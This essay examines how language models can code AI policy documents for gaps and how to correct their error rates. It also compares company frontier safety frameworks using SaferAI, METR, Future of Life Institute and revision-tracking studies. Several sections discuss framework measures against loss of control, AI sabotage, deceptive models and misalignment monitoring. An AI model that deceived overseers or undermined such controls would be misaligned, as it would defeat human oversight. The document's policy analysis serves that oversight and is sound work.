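Splitting a document into sections can create a false gap by separating a rule from its explanation. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" in a footnote, so a model that reads only the thresholds might report that the framework never defines the term. Splitting can also hide a gap, because one wrong "yes" is enough to mark the whole document as covering a topic. If a model wrongly marks 1% of sections as covering a topic, and its errors are independent, a document with 40 sections has a 33% chance of being marked as covering a topic it never addresses.

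The instructions given to a language model can make a topic look missing from a policy. Semitsu and colleagues, of the Japan AI Safety Institute, published the prompt they use to extract activities from policy documents. Under this prompt, the model must assign each activity to exactly one of 15 categories. If a government promises to share reports of cyberattacks with companies, the model has to choose between information sharing and security. The passage doesn't count toward the other category, which may then look empty. The model must also give a second-best category when its confidence is below 0.6, which partly solves this problem. An analyst should read those alternatives before reporting a gap.

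The same prompt defines an activity as a clearly defined action by a specific actor. A sentence like "risks should be managed" might not qualify, and the output would then look the same as if the document had never mentioned risk management.

A program can check whether each quotation occurs in the document, which catches passages the model has invented. The comparison has to ignore line breaks and hyphens, or it will reject genuine quotations from PDF files and create false gaps. This check can't catch a genuine quotation that is about something else. It also can't verify a score of "not addressed", because there is nothing to quote.

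Scores can also vary from one run to the next. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) ran each of eight models three times on the same reports of AI-related harm. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Researchers can choose among many models, prompts and settings, and they sometimes make these choices without noticing because the software fills in default values. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for false conclusions caused by these choices. It defines the risk as the probability of reaching a false conclusion with a randomly chosen reasonable configuration. The paper concerns statistical regressions, but the same problem can occur in a gap analysis. An analyst who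 tries ten prompts and publishes the result with the most striking omissions may be reporting an effect of the prompt. It is safer to fix the configuration in advance, then publish how the gaps change under a few alternatives.

For the final check, the human readers need the original documents, including some in which the model found nothing. They should also measure agreement on the unit that the study reports, whether that is sentences or whole policies. Amaral and colleagues' annotations had a kappa of 0.71 for individual sentences and 0.87 for whole policies. Readers can disagree about which sentence covers a topic and still agree that the policy covers it.

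### Asking a model what is missing

Instead of scoring a policy item by item, researchers could ask a model what the policy leaves out, but models have done poorly on tests of this ability. For *AbsenceBench* (2025), researchers deleted passages from documents, gave models both the original and shortened versions, and asked what was missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% on finding inserted text, using a measure that combines precision and recall, but scored 56.9% lower on average on finding deleted text.

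Finding gaps in a safety framework is harder than the AbsenceBench task, because there is no complete original to compare the framework with. The benchmark also covers only literal deletions, not missing reasoning or evidence. AbsenceBench warns that even a model that solves the benchmark may not handle omissions well in practice. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

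*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness, and a remedy for it, by having models review clinical notes, some of which lacked an important fact. In one example, a model that judged the whole note passed every version, including the incomplete one. Checking each fact separately identified the missing fact, and a physician who did not know the result agreed that it was absent.

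This is a good reason to ask the model about each item on the reference list separately when coding policy documents. "Does this framework say who can stop a deployment? Quote the passage" is a better prompt than "What does this framework omit?" The model then looks for text that is present, which it does well, and the analyst infers an omission if it finds none.

### One model for a thousand documents

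The MIT AI Governance Map applies this item-by-item approach to AGORA, the database of AI policy documents run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map's reference list includes 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues worked with CSET on the pilot and presented it in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in October 2025.

According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison covered cost as well as agreement. CSET's notice of the April update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), reports that the map has since grown to over 1,000 documents.

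CSET's summary doesn't include figures for how often the chosen model agreed with the reviewers. Even perfect agreement on six documents would be weak evidence of how the model would do on a thousand. A model that makes no mistakes of a given kind in six randomly chosen documents could still make them in up to 39% of all documents, at 95% confidence.

Rare topics are a bigger problem. By the map's own count, only 9 of 684 US federal documents mention risks from interactions between several AI systems, so a random sample of six would have about an 8% chance of including one. Without such a document, the test can't measure whether the model recognises the topic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is under way and uses spot checks in the meantime.

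#### Validation in a related project

The same initiative has published detailed agreement figures for its AI Incident Tracker, which classifies incidents rather than policies. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and settled on final answers. The researchers compared the eight models' classifications with these answers. On three of the five classification schemes, several models agreed with the final answers at least as closely as the two experts had agreed with each other.

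This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models were compared with the experts' final answers, while the experts were compared with each other. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the experts make their mistakes independently, and their final answers are always right. The experts will then agree with each other 68% of the time, but a model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the final answers 80% of the time. The model scores 12 points above the human baseline even though it is no more accurate than either expert.

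The experts' agreement with each other, the baseline for the models, was only 0.31 for severity of harm on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.56 for the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, but four of the eight models scored below zero there, meaning worse than chance. After the researchers added five clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five schemes. They had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may not carry over to others. They plan to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

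#### Credit for the wrong topic

In the pilot of the Governance Map, the most covered risk was "governance failure", meaning the failure of institutions and rules to keep AI under control. Laws and policies use many words about governance, and the model tends to count these as coverage even when they don't concern the risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later warned that the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough" to support the ranking. Its current dashboard still lists governance failure among the most covered risks, though the initiative notes there that the scores indicate only broad patterns.

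Requiring quotations wouldn't have prevented this error. A law that sets up an oversight board has plenty of sentences about governance to quote, but it may never mention that the board could fail.

According to the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team's April 2026 update replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. In the rubric that Hung and colleagues reproduce, a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out clear measures, typically in at least a paragraph. According to a note, the document has to address the risk itself, so a description of governance structures no longer counts as coverage of governance failure unless the document explains how those structures might fail.

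Even under this rubric, the model coded 267 of the 684 federal documents as addressing governance failure, more than for any other risk except attacks on AI systems. Either the problem persists or many of these documents do discuss how governance can fail. People could settle the question by reading a few dozen of the 267.

The three-point scale also has no clear score for a precise duty that a law imposes in one sentence, such as a ban or a reporting deadline. Such a duty is too specific for a 2, which excludes specific measures, and too short for a typical 3. If the model assigns a 2, a binding rule will look like a passing remark in the results.

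Hung and colleagues use the scores to calculate breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that score 3. Undeserved credit raises breadth and lowers depth. Suppose 100 documents mention a risk and 40 of them treat it in detail, so depth is 40%. If the model also gives a 2 to 50 documents that only seem to mention the risk, breadth rises by half and depth falls to 27%. A reader might conclude that legislators mention the risk everywhere but treat it superficially, when much of the apparent superficial treatment is the model's mistake.

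### Comparing documents in pairs

Semitsu and colleagues automated a crosswalk. For each pair of documents, their method has four steps:

1. A model extracts activities from both documents and assigns them to the 15 categories, such as security, data quality and international cooperation.
2. For each category, a model summarises what each document contains.
3. It compares the two summaries and describes the differences.
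4. It scores their similarity from 0 ("mostly different") to 5 ("nearly identical"). If either document has no activity in the category, the score is 0.

The researchers applied the method to ten documents, pairing the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of the other nine. Those nine included guidance from Southeast Asian governments, South Korea's AI law and the US government's 2025 AI action plan. Five models scored each pair on 15 categories, for a total of 675 scores. Scores differed most between models on the authentication of AI-generated content, for example by watermarks.

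Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs, in which the second document was a US policy from 2023 or 2025. On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the prompt lacked examples and detailed scoring rules. They recommend the method for drafting comparisons that people then review.

A difference of 1 to 2 points matters less the more people differ among themselves. Semitsu and colleagues report high agreement between the three annotators and publish all 90 of their scores. By the same measure, the annotators differed from one another by 0.78 points on average. The models differed from the annotators by more than that, but the best model wasn't much further away.

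The annotators disagreed more about zeros, which matter most for finding gaps. One gave nine zeros, and the other two gave three each. Both of the others saw at least slight similarity in all six additional cases. An analyst who treated every zero as a possible gap would have three times as many to investigate if they relied on the first annotator instead of either of the others.

A similarity score of zero is also ambiguous. It can mean that one document doesn't cover the topic, that neither does, or that both cover it in entirely different ways. Only the first two are omissions. The summaries may show which case applies, but the scores and their averages can't. A better design would record whether each document covers each topic, and score similarity only when both do.

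The agreement between people and models also doesn't cover extraction, the step most likely to cause false gaps. Semitsu and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 extract and classify the activities once, then gave the same extracts to all five models. If ChatGPT missed the only passage on data quality, every model would treat the topic as absent. They recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, which would help with scoring but wouldn't recover a passage missing from the shared extracts.

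The annotators wouldn't necessarily have noticed either, because they received the extracted activities, the models' summaries and the comparison. Seeing this material may also have brought their scores closer to each other's and to the models'. To test the whole method, the annotators would have to read the original documents and list the activities themselves before seeing any of the models' output.

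### Correcting the totals

Researchers can correct a model's estimate of the share of documents that address a topic if they know its sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often it avoids each kind of mistake. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of documents addressing the topic that the model labels correctly. Specificity is the share of documents not addressing the topic that the model labels correctly.

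The model's observed share consists of correct and undeserved credit:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

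Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 finds a topic in 30% of 1,000 laws. The true share is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 14%.

| | Model finds the topic | Model finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law addresses the topic | 129 | 14 | 143 |
| Law does not address it | 171 | 686 | 857 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model misses 171 of the 857 real gaps, or 20%, but only 14 of the 700 gaps it reports are false. A reader who spot-checked the reported gaps would find 98% of them correct and might not realize that more than half of the reported coverage is wrong.

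The size of the error depends on how common the topic is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a topic that 10% of laws address would be coded as present in 27% of them, while a topic that 50% address would be coded as present in 55%. Lee and colleagues show that the raw share is too high when a topic's true share is below a threshold, here 67%, and too low when it is above. Neglected topics therefore look less neglected than they are, and the measured differences between topics are smaller than the real ones.

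The ranking of topics can also change if the model's specificity differs between them. If its specificity for governance failure were 61%, it would label 39% of documents as addressing the topic even if none did. Hung and colleagues report that same share, so without an estimate of specificity, readers can infer very little from it about how many documents address the risk.

#### How much human coding it takes

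Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from documents that people have also coded, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected share:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed share among *n* documents, *t* is the corrected share, *a* is sensitivity and *b* is specificity. People have coded *m*₁ documents that address the topic and *m*₀ that don't.

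If people coded 100 documents that lack the topic and 100 that address it, the 95% interval around the example's 14% would run from about 4% to 25%. More than 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so coding 160 documents that lack the topic and 40 that address it would narrow the interval to between 5% and 23% for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues recommend coding about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

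The correction applies only to the total. It shows that about 171 of the 300 credited laws don't address the topic, but not which ones.

#### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable as *J* approaches zero. In the example, *J* is 0.7. If it were 0.2, the same errors in the numerator would change the result 3.5 times as much.

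Fiedler also warns against estimating error rates on one group and using them for another. In a test with biology questions, a model grading two other models' answers had a *J* of 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. In one such comparison, correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate.

The same could happen with policy documents. Suppose 30% of laws and 30% of company frameworks address a topic, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. If its specificity is 0.9 for laws but 0.75 for frameworks, a researcher who uses the laws' error rates to correct the results for both groups will get 30% for laws, which is right, but 43% for frameworks. Companies would seem to address the topic much more often than legislators, although the true rates are the same.

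Fiedler's simulations favour another method, called PPI++, which starts from a human-coded sample of the documents under study:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all documents − model's share in sample).

Suppose people find the topic in 14 of 100 randomly chosen documents, and the model finds it in 29 of the same 100 and in 30% of the whole collection. The model finds the topic slightly less often in the sample than in the collection, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate rises by half the one-point difference, from 14% to 14.5%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model is useless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the share that people found.

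Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the topic is more common in the human-coded sample than in the full collection, provided that the model's error rates are the same in both. PPI++ can be biased then. In a study of AI policies, researchers who can code a random sample of their own documents should use PPI++. Those who must take error rates from elsewhere need the older correction and a good reason to think those rates apply to their documents.

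The older correction can't recover a topic that the model never finds. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed share is zero, the formula gives a true share of zero or less, however poor the model's sensitivity. The Governance Map also found no federal document that mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems. People can check that result by reading a random sample of the 684 documents, just as they would check documents that a keyword search didn't flag.

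## What comparisons of company safety frameworks have found

In the most detailed comparison of safety frameworks so far, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Other organisations have compared many of the same companies using shorter lists of criteria or looser rules. Their comparisons confirm some of the gaps, but a few of the best-known findings rest mainly on SaferAI's list. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since January 2026.

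### SaferAI's scores

The study's 65 criteria fall into four areas that count equally. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, risk analysis its limits and thresholds, risk treatment its safeguards, and risk governance who decides and who checks. For each of the 780 scores, Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and advice to the company, more than 100,000 words in all. They revised the paper in March 2026, but Anthropic's scores are still based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

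| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
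| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **51%** | **75%** | **54%** | **28%** | **47%** |

The frameworks contain some good provisions despite their low total scores. Nine of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic gets 100% for specifying how often it tests its models, and Naver, second from last overall, gets 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Amazon writes nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses.

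The difference between the median and the peer ceiling is largest for governance, at 55 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk committees and auditors from banking or aviation but mostly haven't. The difference is only 11 points for risk analysis, where they suspect good methods don't exist yet.

#### No search for unknown risks

Eight companies score 0% on processes for discovering new kinds of risk, and the other four score 10%. Most companies start from a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and test their models for those. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding such risks.

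Meta is a partial exception. Its framework describes periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises, and allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50% and 75% for these provisions, but under two criteria about monitoring after release, so someone who read only the risk identification results would conclude that Meta has no such provisions.

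#### No measurable limit on risk

All twelve companies score below 25% on defining the risk they are willing to accept. Some describe how bad an outcome would have to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm, xAI wrote of more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Meta lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage through automated fraud. None of them states how likely such an outcome may be before the company stops, so a reader can't tell whether a company would accept a one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths or only a one-in-a-million chance.

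No company describes how it would set such a limit, either. Almost all scores for consulting the public or outside experts on the limit are 0%.

Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities are also vague. Eight companies score 10% or less for quantifying them, and several use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more precise. A model crosses that threshold if it produces a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

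#### Thin measures against loss of control

Measures for keeping people in control of a model with aims of its own have a median score of 6%, the lowest of any kind of safeguard. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%. It lists goals for its measures, such as making a model unable to independently carry out tasks that risk severe harm, but gives no test for whether the measures meet them. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety without describing how. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches" for models at its highest misalignment level, and that its misalignment levels are too exploratory to have criteria for acceptable risk.

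These are plans for research, which may be all a company can honestly offer, but an outsider cannot judge from them whether the company will be ready in time.

#### Discretion over pauses

No company scores above 50% for its policy on stopping work when safeguards fall short, and eight score 25% or less. OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" is among the firmest, but it doesn't cover withdrawing a model already on the market. Meta would stop only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so its commitment might not apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions.

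Executives also make the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership can accept remaining risks and decide without its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

#### Little independent oversight

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the only senior post of this kind that scores above 25% in the study. Only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers. OpenAI and Naver score 90% for oversight by a board committee, and no other company scores above 25%. Seven companies have no internal audit in their frameworks: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere.

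Outside audits are more common but often narrow. Anthropic promised an audit about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether the report was correct. All twelve companies score 0% on another item, a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

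### Doubtful scores

Because Stelling and colleagues published their reasons, readers can check the scores, and a few don't hold up well.

They write that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. But under xAI's August 2025 framework, the version they scored, the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The study's glossary gives the share of harmful requests refused as an example of such a measure, so the gap they report doesn't seem to exist. They also write that OpenAI doesn't explain why the risks it left out fail its criteria for inclusion, although its *Preparedness Framework* gives reasons for leaving out persuasion.

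The peer ceiling of 28% for risk analysis appears to be too low. It equals OpenAI's score, which would mean that no company beats OpenAI on any criterion that counts in this area. But G42 scores 90% to OpenAI's 10% for describing how secure a dangerous model must be, and Google DeepMind scores 50% to OpenAI's 25% for connecting its thresholds to its safeguards. The correct ceiling must therefore be higher than 28%, and the overall ceiling, which is the average of the four areas, must be higher than 51%. This weakens the suggestion that risk analysis lags because the methods don't exist, since companies seem to have more to learn from each other than the table indicates.

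SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which has the best score on several criteria, including 90% for its risk committee. Meta, the runner-up on that criterion, has 25%. SaferAI's advice may therefore have raised both G42's rank and the top scores against which the study compares the other companies.

Some figures in the text also differ from those in the tables. For example, in the text Meta leads risk analysis with 30%, but in the tables OpenAI leads it with 28%.

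These problems matter much more for claims about single companies than for the overall finding that scores are low. With 65 criteria, each is worth about 1.5% of the total on average, so raising a company's score on one from 10% to 75% would add about one percentage point to its total. It would take dozens of such errors, all in the same direction, to raise the median from 18% to a respectable score.

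The scores may even overstate how good the frameworks are, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies describe a process, not whether the process is any good. A company gets credit for setting a precise threshold even if that threshold is far too high.

### METR's count of common elements

METR made a simpler comparison of the same twelve companies, checking which of nine elements each policy contains. In its December 2025 edition, every policy has measures against misuse, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. METR doesn't score how strong these are, but comparing its counts with SaferAI's scores shows how much of the coverage is shallow.

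| Element | Policies that contain it (METR) | Quality (SaferAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 11 | 0% to 74% |
| Measures against misuse | 12 | 10% to 40% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None above 50%, eight at 25% or less |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 0% to 90%, five at 0% |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Seven at 10% or less |
| Accountability | 12 | 7% to 49% for governance as a whole |

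METR and SaferAI agree well on tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. METR finds five policies without this element, and SaferAI gives five companies 0% on the matching criterion. METR counts nine policies that cover the timing of tests, but only five companies score above 10% on this at SaferAI, so at least four of the nine do little more than mention it.

METR counts security as present in xAI's framework, whereas SaferAI gives it 0% because xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". On SaferAI's scale, 0% is for topics a company never mentions, so this sentence arguably deserved 10%. A reader would learn little from either result about how well xAI protects its models.

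METR also lists the dangers that each policy covers. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Six cover the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's cover manipulating people's beliefs.

METR lists three dangers for OpenAI, counting only the categories that OpenAI formally tracks, and none of them is loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score for coverage of risks, 63%, partly for its categories on autonomy and on models that undermine safeguards. They call these categories "tracked", but OpenAI lists them under its Research Categories. Whether OpenAI's 2025 framework omits loss of control therefore depends on whether a topic still under study counts as covered.

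METR took its nine elements from the policies themselves, so its counts cannot confirm or refute the finding that companies don't search for unknown risks.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, including survey responses from five of the companies. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the Institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

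On safety frameworks, one of the six areas, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". According to the Future of Life Institute, some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. In its view, xAI has no link between crossing a threshold and releasing a model.

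This agreement gives SaferAI's findings only limited support because the two sources are closely related. The Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the underlying evidence. The agreement shows that other experts, working from similar material, reached similar judgments, but it can't show that the list includes the right items or that SaferAI found every relevant passage.

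The grades are also hard to analyze, because each expert chose how to weight the indicators and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how far the experts agreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, although none of the four has a published framework. The Institute says that ratings of Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they operate under in China, but this doesn't explain why DeepSeek did worse than Alibaba Cloud.

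### Which gaps have independent support

The most widely supported finding is that pause commitments are weak. METR, working from its own list, found no conditions for halting development in four of the twelve policies. Williams and Freund, who studied only Anthropic, described how its default changed in version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. These analysts read the passages similarly even though they want different things from companies.

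Weak protection against loss of control also appears in more than one comparison. The Institute grades "existential safety" separately, using indicators that don't come from SaferAI, such as whether a company monitors its own models for misalignment during internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. The grades cover research and practice as well as written policy, which suggests that the gap extends beyond the frameworks.

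The findings of weak governance and unclear thresholds have some outside support. Stelling and colleagues cite Ben Robinson and James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who pointed to weak governance structures in 2024, and Matteo Pistillo, who criticised unclear definitions of thresholds in 2025. That support doesn't necessarily extend to the specific governance items on SaferAI's list. The list includes an executive risk officer and an internal audit function because they are standard in banking, but a company could have effective oversight in another form, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust that receives Anthropic's safety reports. SaferAI does give separate credit for that.

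Two findings depend mostly on the standard that SaferAI staff helped to write: the lack of a search for unknown risks, and the lack of a limit that combines severity with probability. Anyone can check that these passages are absent, so the gaps in the text are probably real. Whether they are faults depends on whether AI companies should follow aviation's example.

### The companies' case

Companies can fairly reply that the comparison is premature. Aviation built up its practices over decades, partly by learning from crashes, whereas the first AI safety framework dates from 2023. Stelling and colleagues accept this and describe their criteria as an aspiration that current practice may be unable to meet.

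The reply is more convincing for some gaps than for others. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability that a new model will help someone start a pandemic, so a company may omit that figure because it doesn't know it. But appointing an internal auditor requires no new science. Microsoft and Amazon score only 24% and 22% on governance, though both are large, established corporations.

The companies' other main argument is flexibility. Microsoft writes that it uses thresholds without numbers because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of risks is still developing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also cite Anthropic's argument that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. A company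 that must stop work when a model reaches some level has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't reached it.

How much vague wording matters depends on the purpose of a framework. Words like "may" and "as appropriate" do little harm in a working document from which a company learns, but they leave regulators and the public nothing to enforce if they are supposed to hold the company to it. California and the EU have made frameworks a way to hold companies accountable, whatever the companies originally intended.

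Under the law, California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments create legal exposure, but respond that the purpose of frameworks is accountability.

Security can justify leaving out some details, such as how a company protects its model weights. OpenAI also writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. But Amazon described its security at length and got the study's highest security score, 74%, so companies can publish much more detail than xAI's single sentence. Security is an even weaker reason for not saying who may stop a release.

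### Frameworks published since January 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by the summer several companies had replaced the texts that SaferAI scored. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces how individual commitments changed from one version to the next. It covers the published frameworks of all twelve companies, seven of which have at least two versions. For twelve of the nineteen revisions, Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new text and recorded whether it had become stronger, become weaker or disappeared. A change counted only if it affected what the company must do, when, for whom or how firmly. Most of the other seven revisions are Anthropic's and come with a redline.

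Six of the twelve revisions Zhu traced date from 2026. In the table, "weaker" includes commitments the company removed or moved to another document. The last column gives the framework grades from the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and from the July edition.

| Company | Weaker | Stronger | New | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2 to 3.0) | 56 | 4 | 26 | C+ to B− |
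| Google DeepMind (3.0 to 3.1) | 6 | 10 | 11 | C+ to C |
| Meta (1.1 to 2) | 11 | 13 | 57 | D+ to C− |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | Not graded |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | Not graded |
| xAI (December to June) | 24 | 10 | 10 | D+ to D |
| **Total** | **117** | **45** | **121** | |

Of the 162 existing commitments that changed in substance, 72% became weaker. The companies also added 121 new commitments, slightly more than they weakened, and almost half of the new ones are Meta's. The count for Naver is too high because its first version is public only as a summary. Companies were filling some gaps while opening others, which looking only at the weakened commitments would not reveal.

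Zhu puts the share of revisions that weakened a framework at 78% before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The share should have risen if fear of fines were making companies more cautious, though with so few revisions the drop is weak evidence either way.

The grades don't always move in the same direction as the counts. Anthropic's grade rose even though it weakened far more commitments than it strengthened, and Google DeepMind's fell even though it strengthened more than it weakened. This may be partly because Zhu counts every commitment once, while a reviewer can decide that a promise of outside audits matters more than ten minor deletions. The reviewers could also have become stricter, or compared Google DeepMind with improved competitors, and the panel gained a member between the editions. xAI's June framework may have come too late for the Institute's cut-off date.

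One weakness of Zhu's coding is that no second person coded anything independently. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, with an alpha of about 0.9. This agreement supports the direction of the findings, but models from one company could all misread a commitment in the same way.

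A reader can't rely on the companies to point out what they changed. Zhu also compared the twelve revisions with the companies' own accounts of them, such as changelogs and blog posts. For the eight revisions that had an account, the companies didn't mention 30% of the changes and only hinted at another 34%, for example by naming a group of commitments without making clear what had happened to a particular one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but the justification doesn't have to list every commitment that changed.

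#### Which gaps have closed

Coverage of loss of control has improved most. METR's table from December 2025 lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks for Meta, which has since added loss of control as a third area. OpenAI now has three tiers for loss of control, and Anthropic has added sabotage by AI systems. These additions would count as filled gaps under METR's method, but much of the gap would remain under SaferAI's. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes in its tiers how capable and deceptive a model is, but ties no safeguard to a particular tier. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta's new provisions as a constructive attempt, but judged the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

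The gap on acceptable risk has narrowed at OpenAI. In its new framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also promises safety margins, and says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But it doesn't publish the estimates, and it still doesn't give a probability above which a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed the levels it decides are "acceptable".

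Nine of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 10% or less on watching for outside changes that make a model more dangerous, such as more skilled attackers. OpenAI has also begun to address this smaller gap by listing outside research, market analyses and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments.

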